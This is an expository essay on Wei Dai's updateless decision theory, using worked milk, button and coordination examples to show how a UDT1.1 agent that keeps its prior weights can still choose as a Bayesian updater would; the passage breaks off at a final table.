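# Updateless decision theory: how an agent that never conditions on its observations can act as if it had updated

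## Conditioning on evidence, and the proposal to do without it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal about how an agent should choose when it is unsure which of several possible worlds it lives in. On most accounts, a rational agent revises its beliefs whenever it learns something, then acts on the revised beliefs. A UDT agent never changes the probabilities it first assigned to the possible worlds, though it may still act differently after different observations. Wei Dai (2009) set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members were then arguing over paradoxes in existing decision theories.

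### The standard recipe

A carton of milk has stood overnight in a warm kitchen, and its owner wants some in their coffee. If 20 of every 100 cartons left out like this turn sour, the owner gives a weight of 0.2 to the possible world where the milk is sour and 0.8 to the one where it is good. A prior weight is a number like these, which an agent attaches to a possible world before it observes anything. A full set of prior weights, adding up to one, is a prior.

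The owner sniffs the carton. Sour milk smells sour nine times in ten, and good milk seems to one time in ten, perhaps because of a dried drop on the spout. These two figures are likelihoods, meaning how probable an observation would be if a given world were the real one. Of the 20 sour cartons, 18 smell sour, and so do 8 of the 80 good ones. Since 18 of these 26 cartons are sour, a sour smell raises the owner's probability of sour milk from 0.2 to 18/26, or about 0.69, which is called the posterior.

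Conditioning, or updating, is the step from prior to posterior. For a world w and an observation x, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | x) = P(w) × P(x | w) / Σ P(v) × P(x | v),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the possible worlds v. Multiplying by the likelihood shrinks the worlds that fit the observation badly, and removes altogether any world in which the observation could not have occurred. Dividing by the sum rescales what remains so that it adds up to one again.

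To decide what to do with the milk, the owner needs both beliefs and utilities, which are numbers that express how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose coffee with good milk is worth 10, coffee with sour milk −20, and black coffee 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Before the sniff, pouring the milk has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it is better than black coffee. After a sour smell, the expected utility of pouring falls to about −10.8, so black coffee is better. After a sniff that reveals nothing, only 2 cartons in 74 are sour, and the expected utility of pouring is about 9.2.

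The standard procedure is to observe, condition on the observation, and choose the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. In the explainer *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) calls this "naive decision theory" and contrasts it with Dai's proposal.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic rationality*, counts conditioning as part of Bayesian orthodoxy, but reports that most philosophers do not seem to believe in any rule that ties present beliefs to past ones. In their view, rational agents fit their beliefs to their current evidence, and their past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. UDT is at the opposite extreme, since it gives authority only to the agent's earliest beliefs.

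### Choosing a policy in advance

The milk's owner could also have settled the matter before the sniff, by deciding what to do in the event of a sour smell and what to do otherwise. Such a plan is a small policy. In general a policy is a complete rule that gives an output for every possible input, where the input is everything the agent has observed and remembers at the moment of choice. With two possible observations and two possible acts there are four policies, and the prior weights are enough to score them all:

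| Policy | Expected utility before the sniff |
|---|---|
| Pour the milk whatever the smell | 4 |
| Drink the coffee black whatever the smell | 0 |
| Pour only if there is no sour smell | 6.8 |
| Pour only if there is a sour smell | −2.8 |

The best policy leads the owner to the same acts as sniffing first and then conditioning on the smell. This is because the score of any policy is the sum of two parts, one from the cases with a sour smell and one from the cases without. Pouring contributes −2.8 in the first group and 6.8 in the second, while black coffee contributes 0 in both. The owner can therefore find the best policy by picking the better act for each group separately.

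Conditioning on the sour smell only divides the −2.8 by 0.26, the prior probability of a sour smell, which gives the −10.8 of the earlier calculation. Dividing every option's value by the same positive number does not change which option is best, so the planner, who uses the prior throughout, agrees with the updater, who conditions on the smell.

The planner also needs no information that the updater lacks. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, an article in economic theory, points out that the Bayesian framework already assumes the decision maker has beliefs about how states of the world and signals are related before any signal arrives. This is demanding, because the decision maker must think through every possible signal in advance. But an agent that has these beliefs and its utilities has all it needs to score policies in a case like the milk.

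The agreement extends beyond single choices. According to AlephNeil, a player who faces several decisions in a row can still use the standard recipe by working backwards from the end, provided that the game ends after a limited number of moves, the player remembers what happened earlier, and only the player's own moves and chance determine the course of play. Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if its later choices match its earlier plans, and Weinstein (2012) names dynamic consistency as an advantage of Bayesian inference. In the setting he studies, it is equivalent to immunity from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. He also finds that a decision maker who rarely departs from Bayes' rule is vulnerable only to small Dutch books.

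This makes the proposal to drop conditioning look odd. If planning ahead and updating lead to the same acts, there is little to gain from replacing updating with planning.

### Where the plan and the later choice come apart

The case for doing without conditioning comes from problems in which the policy that looks best beforehand looks wrong after the observation. Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a simple example. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is an excellent judge of what people will do, and will give the traveller a lift only if he expects to be paid when they reach town. In a comment under his explainer, AlephNeil assigns a value of 0 to being left in the desert, 10 to reaching town, and −1 to paying the driver.

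Before the car arrives, a policy of paying in town is worth 9, while a policy of refusing is worth 0 because the driver foresees the refusal and leaves. But a traveller who follows the standard recipe would, once in town, condition on being there and so exclude the possibility that the car drove off. The traveller would then compare 9 for paying with 10 for walking away, and walk away. The driver foresees this too, so such a traveller never gets to town.

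We could split the value of a milk policy into separate parts because the outcome when there was no smell did not depend on what the owner would have done after a smell. We can't do that here, because the traveller's fate in the desert depends on what the traveller would do in town, even though a traveller who stays in the desert never makes that choice. AlephNeil's explainer attributes this to a new kind of element in the game, mechanical participants that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out yet. He nicknames them "telepathic robots".

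Whether such a reversal counts against conditioning is disputed. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires a person's choices to fit together over time. He draws on Hedden's time-slice rationality (2015), on which a person at different moments is not in principle a single unified decision maker. Someone who accepts this can hold that the traveller in town has no reason to honour a plan that suited the traveller in the desert. The argument for UDT from cases like this one needs the opposite premise, that an agent's way of choosing is flawed if it predictably abandons its own best plan. The numbers are enough to establish that the two standards lead to different choices, but not which standard an agent ought to meet.

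### From a forum puzzle to a named theory

The puzzle behind UDT appeared on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, when the site was only weeks old. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a reliable predictor that asks an agent for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum if it was the kind of agent that pays when it loses. Paying looks good before the toss but bad once the agent knows it has lost. The agent can't bind itself in advance, for instance by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing, because it learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed. Only its way of making decisions can get it to pay.

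Dai's post followed on 13 August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum, had been developing timeless decision theory but had not published it, and Dai saw little hope that he would do so soon. Dai therefore combined ideas already under discussion on the forum with some of his own. He treated the agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output, and he remarked in passing that in his scheme Bayesian updating is "not done explicitly". According to a note at the end of the post, the idea later "came to be called" updateless decision theory. AlephNeil, who was thanked for his exposition, credited the theory to both Dai and Nesov.

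The idea is older than these few months suggest. The *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, dates a first sketch to an email that Dai sent to a mailing list in March 2006 and later described as a "proto-UDT". It also quotes a passage that presents Dai's work as following that of the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by choosing an overall policy. The passage mentions a similar procedure that Meacham proposed in 2010. In February 2010 Dai revised his first version, UDT1, in which the agent chooses an output for the input it has actually received. In the revision, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy and then acts on it.

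Informal summaries tend to omit that difference. One reader of AlephNeil's explainer summarised the theory as "Choose strategies, not actions." AlephNeil himself said that the agent follows the standard procedure but skips the conditioning, so it maximises its unconditional expected utility, the average it would compute from the prior. When another reader complained that pages of discussion and diagrams contained only one sentence on what UDT is, AlephNeil replied that he did not think there was very much more to it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* gives "priorism" as an alternative name for the driving idea, and some later writers prefer that label.

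### The objection that the agent ignores evidence

Stated this briefly, the theory sounds hopeless. A participant in a later discussion on the forum objected that if UDT is "truly updateless, then it's worthless because a decision theory that ignores evidence is terrible". The same person argued that a blackjack player gains nothing by thinking about the cards that other versions of the player drew in other possible worlds, and that nobody should buy a lottery ticket already known to have lost, however good its chances were before the draw. The milk example raises the same worry. By the prior weights, pouring is worth 4 and black coffee 0, so an owner who keeps those weights after smelling sour milk seems bound to pour.

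Dai claimed from the start that an agent could act as if it had updated without conditioning on its observations. An example in his 2009 post, under the heading "Return of Bayes", uses an urn with five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores each forecast, so the agent does best on average by stating the true proportion of red balls left in the urn. Dai's agent should work this out and answer 5/10 on the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who conditioned on every draw would give the same answers.

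The table of policies for the milk partly explains how this could be, since prior weights alone were enough to pick out the right plan. But the agent in UDT1 doesn't make a plan. It waits for its input and then, having already smelled sour milk, chooses a single act using weights that still assign 0.8 to good milk.

The objector also did not see how UDT would differ from ordinary updating if evidence did affect the decision in some unusual way. A defence of UDT therefore has to explain how a sour smell can change what the agent does while the probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and why such an agent would ever act differently from one that conditions.

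## The algorithm step by step

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1, is a short algorithm that takes an input, scores each output it could give, and returns the one with the highest score. The scoring includes every possible world at its original prior weight and uses the input at only one point.

### The agent as a program inside its possible worlds

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision procedure, a program with source code S. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. To work out how S should choose, Dai first asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

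The most direct consequences are for other programs that call S as a subroutine. If S returns Y instead of Z on input X, any program that calls S with X receives Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can work out what difference this makes. Dai also counts programs that never call S but contain something closely tied to it, such as a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of that output. What S returns then helps to determine how such a program runs, although no signal passes between the two. This is a case of logical dependence, in which the result of one computation fixes the result of another, or gives information about it, and the two need not be causally linked.

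Dai models the physical universe as a program that contains S. Because the agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, called world programs. Everything that happens when a world program runs is its execution history. Dai left open how to translate a person's wishes about the physical world into preferences about programs.

The milk example needs four world programs. Each one fixes the state of the milk and the smell, passes the smell to S as input, and continues according to what S returns.

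| World program | Prior weight | Input passed to S | Utility if S returns "pour" | Utility if S returns "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: good milk, no sour smell | 0.72 | "no smell" | 10 | 0 |
| P2: good milk, sour smell | 0.08 | "sour smell" | 10 | 0 |
| P3: sour milk, no sour smell | 0.02 | "no smell" | −20 | 0 |
| P4: sour milk, sour smell | 0.18 | "sour smell" | −20 | 0 |

The weights follow from the earlier figures. For instance, good milk has a weight of 0.8 and smells fine nine times in ten, so P1 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

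### The formula

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, leaves out almost all of the motivation and lists what a UDT1 algorithm has to contain:

- a set of inputs that the algorithm might receive, and a set of outputs that it might produce;
- for each world program, a set of execution histories that it might have, as far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which gives a number to each vector E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, a list with one execution history for every world program;
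- a function M, the "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the world programs would run exactly as in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

When the algorithm receives X, it computes a score for every possible output Y,

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the vectors E, and it returns the output with the highest score. In words, the agent goes through every combination of ways in which its possible worlds might run. It multiplies the value of each combination by how probable that combination would be if S gave the output in question, and adds up the results. For any fixed X and Y, the values of M are never negative and add up to one.

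Dai, who wrote P_Y for the same probabilities, assumed that the agent has some way of finding them. He also marked two parts of the design as provisional. He chose the search through every output because it is easy to describe, but a real agent would need something faster. He called the use of expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics a "temporary placeholder".

U scores a whole list of worlds at once, even though the agent expects only one of them to be real. Dai used vectors because they can represent preferences that link one world to another. For example, an agent might want a certain song to survive in at least one possible world and not care whether it survives in the others. The value of the song's survival in P1 then depends on whether it also survives in P2, so scoring each world separately cannot express this preference.

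### Where the prior weights sit

Most decision problems involve no such links. If the agent's preferences about each world program are independent of what happens in the others, Dai notes, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each one are enough. The utility of a vector is then a weighted sum,

U(E) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + …,

where p1 is the prior weight of P1 and u1(E1) is the value of P1 running as in E1. We can put this into the formula for EU_X(Y) and collect the terms that belong to each world:

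EU_X(Y) = p1 × V1(X, Y) + p2 × V2(X, Y) + ….

V1(X, Y) is the expected utility of what happens in P1 if S returns Y on input X. To calculate it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible execution history of P1 by that history's probability according to M, then adds up the products.

The rearranged formula separates two kinds of number that people tend to call probabilities. The prior weights determine how much each world counts. They don't depend on X or Y, so nothing the agent observes or does can change them. The values of M concern how the world programs would run, and they can differ for every input and output. An agent that knew exactly how each program would run, so that M gave only zeros and ones, might still have no idea which program described its own universe.

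Suppose the owner notices a sour smell, so X is "sour smell". P2 and P4 call S with this input. If S returns "pour", they contribute 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 20 = −2.8 to the score, and if it returns "black", they contribute 0. P1 and P3 call S with "no smell", so their contribution doesn't depend on what S returns for "sour smell". If M predicts that S would return "pour" for "no smell", they add 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.8 to both scores. Pouring therefore scores 4 and black coffee scores 6.8, so the agent drinks its coffee black even though good milk still has a weight of 0.8.

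Pouring regardless of the smell scored 4, and drinking black coffee regardless of the smell scored 0. This comparison seemed to commit the owner to pouring. UDT1 also gives pouring a score of 4 here, but it gives black coffee 6.8 because the sum still includes the worlds without a smell.

### The missing step, and what the input is for

An agent that conditioned on the smell would remove P1 and P3 and rescale the weights of P2 and P4 to about 0.31 and 0.69. UDT1 has no such step, so all the weights stay the same.

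*Towards a New Decision Theory* lets the agent save work by ignoring world programs that never call S with input X and are logically independent of what S returns for X. Such a program adds the same amount to the score of every output, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. It still keeps its weight and may matter for another input. P1, for example, is irrelevant to the owner's choice after a sour smell but contributes more than any other world when the carton smells fine.

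In the formula, X appears only inside M, where it identifies the calls to S that the agent is now answering. An observation can therefore change the agent's choice only by changing which parts of which worlds the choice affects. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a ten-part series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, summarizes this as "Observations are for locating yourself". The agent uses what it sees to find its place among the possibilities and doesn't rule out the others.

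That place may span several worlds. S gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the owner who smells sour milk can't pour in P2, where the milk is good, and abstain in P4, where it is bad. In the tree diagrams of *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil draws a box around all the points where a player sees the same data, because the player must follow the same strategy at all of them.

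The requirement of logical independence keeps certain other worlds in the calculation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a UDT1 agent in town can't ignore the world where the driver left it behind, because the driver's forecast there depends on what S returns in town.

### Two copies that must give different answers

In February 2010 Dai described a problem that UDT1 seemed unable to solve. Omega, a trustworthy stock character in these puzzles, announces that it has copied the agent and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. The agent learns that its number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

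Two people could solve this easily by agreeing beforehand that the one with the number 1 takes A and the one with the number 2 takes B. But a UDT1 agent waits for its input and then scores A and B separately. For each letter, it has to estimate what the other copy will return if it returns that letter itself. Both copies run the same program, and nothing in the problem favours either letter, so Dai assumed that M would treat A and B symmetrically, which leaves two possibilities.

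In the first case, returning A implies that the other copy also returns A, and returning B implies that it also returns B, so both outputs score $0. In the second, returning A implies that the other copy returns B, and returning B implies that it returns A, so both outputs score $10. The agent is then indifferent and might as well return A. But the other copy, which has the input "2", reasons the same way and also returns A, so each copy gets nothing instead of the $10 it expected.

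McAllister's formalism doesn't make this failure inevitable, because it places few restrictions on M. Suppose that, according to M, copy 1 certainly returns A, copy 2 certainly returns B, and neither answer affects the other. Copy 1 would then expect $10 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 would expect the opposite, and both would be right. But it is unclear why M should contain this assignment rather than the reverse, which would work equally well. A designer who already knew the solution could write either one into M, but the same freedom would let a designer make a UDT1 agent choose any output in any problem, including the worst. An M fitted by hand to a single puzzle therefore does little to defend UDT1 as a general method.

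Randomising helps somewhat. AlephNeil's statement of the theory lets an agent choose a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. If each copy returns A with probability p, and their random draws are independent, they give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p = 1/2, so the copies could get $5 each on average. The rule that assigns a letter to each number gets them $10 each every time.

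Dai traced the fault to an assumption he hadn't noticed making. In a comment under *UDT1.01*, he repeats his 2010 explanation that he had often talked as if UDT1 found the best function from inputs to outputs, although the algorithm he had written down looked only for the best output for the current input. He had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best function, because UDT1 allows for logical correlations between different instances of the agent.

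Dai's original post already hinted at the other approach. In the urn example, he suggests that S could approximate the right forecasts by generating random functions from past draws to predictions and computing the average score of each. In the comments, he describes an ideal agent as a giant lookup table (a policy) that its creator has filled in with an optimal output for every input the agent might meet.

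### UDT1.1 chooses the whole policy

The revised algorithm, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. It considers every policy f that it might be following and scores the policies with the formula

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum again runs over all the vectors E. M now takes two arguments instead of three, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as in E if the algorithm followed the policy f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score, applies it to its actual input X, and returns f*(X).

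In the problem with two copies there are four policies.

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are tied, but the tie does no harm here. Both copies do the same calculation on the same list before either uses its number, so any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, leads them to the same policy. If that policy is the third row, each copy looks up its own number, and copy 1 returns A while copy 2 returns B. In UDT1 the tie was between the letters themselves, so a shared tie-breaking rule made both copies return the same letter.

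Dai considered this fix straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. He did not know how to extend it to agents that differ in either respect.

If the agent values its worlds independently, EU(f) is a weighted sum of the expected utility in each world when the agent follows f, still using the original prior weights. The observation X has an even smaller role than in UDT1, because it does not appear in the formula and is used only to look up one entry of the finished policy.

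The LessWrong forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, uses this revised definition, in which the agent follows the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to its prior beliefs.

*UDT1.01* explains the need for the revision by comparing the agent at each possible input to a separate player in one game. Because none of these players has updated, they all have the same utility function, whereas players who updated would each care only about their own branch of events. Players with the same utility function can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone, even when another combination would be better for everyone.

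Suppose, for instance, that Omega paid the two copies $10 each if both returned B, $1 each if both returned A, and nothing if they differed. A copy that treated the other's output as fixed at A would expect $1 from returning A and nothing from returning B, so it would return A. If both copies reasoned this way, each would be right about the other, but each would get $1 instead of $10.

The comparison applies to a UDT1 agent whose M treats the other copy's answer as fixed, which is how *UDT1.01* describes the first version. Dai's UDT1 was meant to allow for correlations between copies. If M accounted for identical copies answering alike, a UDT1 agent would get the $10 in this second game. But the same M would fail in Dai's original problem, where the copies have to differ, so his example is the stronger argument for choosing a whole policy.

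### What each version computes and what it costs

UDT1.1 needs much more computation than UDT1 to achieve this coordination. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, UDT1.1 has k^n policies to score, because a policy assigns one of the k outputs to each input. UDT1 scores only k outputs each time it receives an input.

| | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent scores | each output for its present input | each policy |
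| Arguments of M | X, Y and E | f and E |
| When the scoring can start | after the input arrives | before any input arrives |
| Scores to compute | k for each input received | k to the power n, once |
| What X does | identifies the calls to S that the agent is answering | selects one entry of f* |

With two outputs and two inputs there are 4 policies. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576, whereas UDT1 would score 2 outputs on each occasion and at most 40 over all the inputs. But as McAllister points out, UDT1.1 has to evaluate the policies only once, because an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility. These figures also slightly understate UDT1's work, because its M may have to estimate what S would return for other inputs, which can be difficult.

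The number of inputs also grows quickly, because an input includes everything the agent remembers. An agent that makes one of two observations at each of ten steps, and chooses between two acts each time, could face about a thousand histories, which would give it roughly 10^308 policies to compare. *UDT1.01* gives the running time of a direct search as double-exponential in the number of steps, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

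A cleverer search can't always avoid this. For any policy, however arbitrary, there could be an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent that follows it exactly and a terrible outcome to any other agent. Knowing how nearly all the other policies perform wouldn't help find the right one. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress depends on assuming more about the environments an agent will face.

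The problem disappears if we assume that the score of a policy is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, and that each part depends only on the output for that input. The agent can then choose the best output for each input separately, which takes n × k comparisons instead of k to the power n. The milk example satisfies this assumption, but Dai's problem with the copies does not, because the value of returning A for "1" depends entirely on the output for "2".

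Where the score splits up in this way, UDT1 and UDT1.1 select the same acts, provided that M in UDT1 correctly treats responses to different observations as independent. If M wrongly treated the owner's responses to both smells as always the same, returning "pour" for a sour smell would imply pouring in all four worlds, and returning "black" would imply black coffee in all four. UDT1 would then compare 4 with 0 and pour the sour milk. UDT1.1 would avoid this mistake because its list of policies includes the one that pours only when there is no sour smell.

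## The button and the sign: how lost influence does the work of updating

The owner of the milk drinks black coffee after a sour smell without lowering the weight given to the possibility that the milk is good. A simpler example makes it easier to see how evidence affects the calculation, because we can remove the evidence, make it perfect and then make it unreliable without changing anything else.

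An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it gains 10 in good worlds and loses 12 in bad worlds, while leaving it alone is worth 0 in every world. Good worlds and bad worlds each have a total prior weight of 0.5, and a UDT agent keeps these weights whatever it sees.

### No sign, then a perfect one

If nothing distinguishes the two kinds of world, every world program calls S with the same input, and S returns the same output in all of them. The expected value of pressing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so the agent doesn't press the button. A Bayesian doesn't press it either, because it has nothing to condition on.

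Now suppose a sign above the button is green in every good world and red in every bad one. The good worlds call S with the input "green", and the bad worlds call it with "red". When the agent sees green, its output affects only the good worlds, where pressing contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 and not pressing contributes 0. What happens in the bad worlds depends on what S returns for "red", so they add the same constant to both scores, which is 0 if S would not press on red and −6 if it would.

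| What S returns for "red" | Score of pressing on green | Score of leaving on green |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5 | 0 |
| Press | −1 | −6 |

Pressing on green is worth 5 more than not pressing in both rows, so the agent doesn't need to know how it would respond to red. In the lower row, pressing on green is worth −1, the same as pressing when there was no sign. Pressing was the worse choice then because not pressing was worth 0. In the lower row, not pressing on green is worth −6, because an agent that presses on red loses in the bad worlds whatever it does on green.

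A Bayesian who sees the green sign values pressing the button at 10, because only good worlds are left. The UDT agent still gives bad worlds half of its total weight, and they cancel out when it compares pressing with not pressing only because its present choice doesn't affect them.

### A sign that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the sign matches the world only 90% of the time. There are now four kinds of world.

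| World | Prior weight | Input passed to S | Utility of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, green sign | 0.45 | "green" | 10 |
| Good, red sign | 0.05 | "red" | 10 |
| Bad, green sign | 0.05 | "green" | −12 |
| Bad, red sign | 0.45 | "red" | −12 |

The good worlds still have a total prior weight of 0.5, and so do the bad ones. But the agent's output on green affects the outcome in only some worlds of each kind. An agent's influence over a kind of world is the total prior weight of the worlds of that kind whose outcome depends on the agent's output for its present input. Without a sign, the agent's influence was 0.5 over each kind. A green sign reduces it to 0.45 over good worlds and 0.05 over bad ones.

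| What the agent sees | Influence over good worlds | Influence over bad worlds | Contribution of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 |
| Red | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 − 5.4 = −4.9 |

A Bayesian who sees green assigns a posterior probability of 0.9 to good worlds and 0.1 to bad ones, and values pressing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. This is the UDT agent's 3.9 divided by 0.5, the prior probability of a green sign. Not pressing is worth 0 in both calculations, so both agents press.

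The influence figures equal the numerators in Bayes' rule. For good worlds after a green sign, both are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, because good worlds have a prior weight of 0.5 and the sign is green in nine tenths of them. The UDT agent's list of world programs therefore already contains the likelihoods, which determine how much of each kind of world its output can affect. The agent gets the numerators without changing any weight and, as in the milk example, doesn't need to do the division.

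The same numbers give the value of each policy the agent could adopt before seeing the sign.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Never press | 0 |
| Always press | −1 |
| Press only on green | 3.9 |
| Press only on red | −4.9 |

The last two figures add up to the −1 for always pressing because they cover separate worlds. UDT1.1 picks the third policy in this list, pressing only on green. When UDT1 sees a green sign, it compares 3.9 for pressing with 0 for not pressing if it expects to leave the button alone on red, or −1 with −4.9 if it expects to press on red. Pressing is better by 3.9 in both cases.

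Losing influence does not by itself change a decision. If the sign's colour were random, a green sign would halve the agent's influence over both good and bad worlds, to 0.25 each. Pressing would then contribute 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which is half the loss with no sign but still worse than leaving the button alone. A green sign makes pressing worthwhile only if it removes sufficiently more influence over bad worlds than over good ones. If the sign is right with probability q, pressing on green contributes 0.5 × (10q − 12(1 − q)), which is positive when q is above 6/11 (about 0.545). A Bayesian would start pressing at the same threshold.

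### More evidence, less influence

Suppose the agent sees a second sign that is also right 90% of the time and errs independently of the first. Each kind of world now splits into four, according to the colours of the two signs.

| Colours of the two signs | Weight of good worlds | Weight of bad worlds | Contribution of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 0.405 | 0.005 | 3.99 |
| Green, red | 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.09 |
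| Red, green | 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.09 |
| Red, red | 0.005 | 0.405 | −4.81 |

After two green signs, the agent has a hundredth of the influence over bad worlds that it had with no sign, and about four fifths of the influence over good worlds. Pressing contributes 4.05 − 0.06 = 3.99. Dividing this by 0.41, the probability of two green signs, gives the Bayesian's figure of about 9.73.

After one green sign and one red sign, the agent has equal influence on both sides, as it did at the start, so it doesn't press. The best policy is to press only if both signs are green, which has an expected value of 3.99 before either sign appears. That is 0.09 more than the agent could get with a single sign, and the whole gain comes from avoiding the loss from pressing when the first sign is green and the second is red.

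A second sign that copied the colour of the first would not change the calculation. It would be green in exactly the worlds where the first was green, so the weights would stay at 0.45 and 0.05, and pressing would still contribute 3.9. An agent that multiplied by the likelihood of 0.9 again, as if the copy were new evidence, would be wrong about which worlds exist. Listing the worlds correctly prevents this double counting, just as using the correct joint likelihood does for a Bayesian.

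The scores shrink as the input becomes more detailed. Ten green signs in a row leave the agent an influence of about 0.17 over good worlds and only 5 in 100 billion over bad ones. If five of the ten signs are green and five are red, in some particular order, its influence is about 3 in a million over good worlds and the same over bad ones. Pressing then contributes about −0.000006, while a Bayesian who saw the same signs would value it at −1, but the two still agree about what to do. The tiny scores would matter only if the choice also had effects outside the worlds where the agent sees those ten signs, because even a slight effect there could outweigh everything the agent could achieve inside them.

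### Why the match is general

The relation between 3.9 and 7.8 comes from rearranging a sum, and the same step works for any number of worlds, inputs and outputs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives each possible observation its own set of available actions, and no action belongs to two of these sets. Pressing on green and pressing on red therefore count as different actions, and a policy selects one action for each observation. The best policy will match a Bayesian's choices if the agent can make these selections one at a time without loss.

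Let each world w have a prior weight P(w), pass an input x(w) to S, and have the utility u(w, a) if S returns a. The expected utility of a policy f is then

EU(f) = Σ P(w) × u(w, f(x(w))),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Now group the worlds by the input they pass to S. The total weight of the group for input x is P(x), the prior probability of that input. Multiplying and dividing each group's part of the sum by P(x) gives

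EU(f) = Σ P(x) × E[u(f(x)) | x],

where the sum now runs over the inputs. E[u(a) | x] is the average utility of output a over the worlds that pass x to S, with each world weighted by P(w)/P(x).

This ratio is the posterior probability of w. Each world program fixes its own input, so the likelihood of x is 1 in every world in the group and 0 in all others. Bayes' rule therefore reduces to dividing P(w) by P(x), and E[u(a) | x] is the expected utility a Bayesian would assign to output a after observing x.

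The output for x appears in only one term of the second sum. The agent can therefore maximise the whole sum by choosing, for each input, the output with the highest E[u(a) | x], which is what a Bayesian would choose. P(x) multiplies the value of every output for that input equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. With one sign, the policy of pressing only on green gets 0.5 × 7.8 from green and 0.5 × 0 from red, for a total of 3.9.

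Where two outputs tie for some input, a UDT agent and a Bayesian might break the tie differently, but neither would lose by it.

### What the derivation assumes

The rearrangement works only if the value of a policy is a sum of values from separate worlds. Since u(w, a) can be any function of what happens in w, the agent can still dislike risk, for example by valuing its second million dollars less than its first. But its preferences about w can't depend on what happens in some other world.

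The derivation also assumes that events in a world depend only on what S returns for the input it receives there. Parfit's hitchhiker violates this assumption, because the output for "in town" also determines what happens in the desert. That output appears in two terms of the sum, so the agent can't choose it by considering only one of them. The assumption would also fail if some of the bad worlds with a red sign contained a machine that imitated the agent's response to green.

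*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* calls such links "cross-branch entanglements". In a dialogue in the essay, an imaginary critic insists that UDT departs from the best play on a subtree only when it has a good reason, meaning a strong enough link to some other branch. A subtree is the part of a game that remains possible after an observation, so the best play on it is what a Bayesian would choose at that point. The other speaker, who represents the essay's view, accepts a qualified version of this: if the prior is trustworthy, updateless choice is optimal wherever updating is, and in some further cases. But he denies that a reason found in the prior is always a good one, since the prior itself may be poor. In the button example the prior is correct by construction, so this doubt doesn't arise.

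The grouping also requires that the agent's policy not affect which input a world passes to S. If pressing the button changed the colour of a later sign, P(x) would depend on f. This dependence is less serious than a link between branches, because an ordinary planner can often handle it by working backwards from the last decision, as AlephNeil's explainer describes.

Finally, P(x) must be greater than zero. Suppose the sign turns amber, a colour it has in none of the agent's worlds. A Bayesian can't condition on this, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A UDT agent doesn't need to divide, but none of its worlds depends on its output for "amber", so pressing the button and leaving it alone have the same score, and the theory favours neither.

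### A preference that links two worlds

The updateless agent no longer acts as if it had updated when it wants the song to survive in at least one possible world. Suppose again that the sign is perfect, and that it is green in one world and red in the other, with each world given a prior weight of 0.5. Pressing the button now preserves the song in the world where the agent presses it, but lowers the agent's utility there by 1. The agent values the song's survival at 10 and gains nothing more if the song survives in both worlds.

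| Policy | Value of the song | Weighted cost of pressing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always press | 10 | 1 | 9 |
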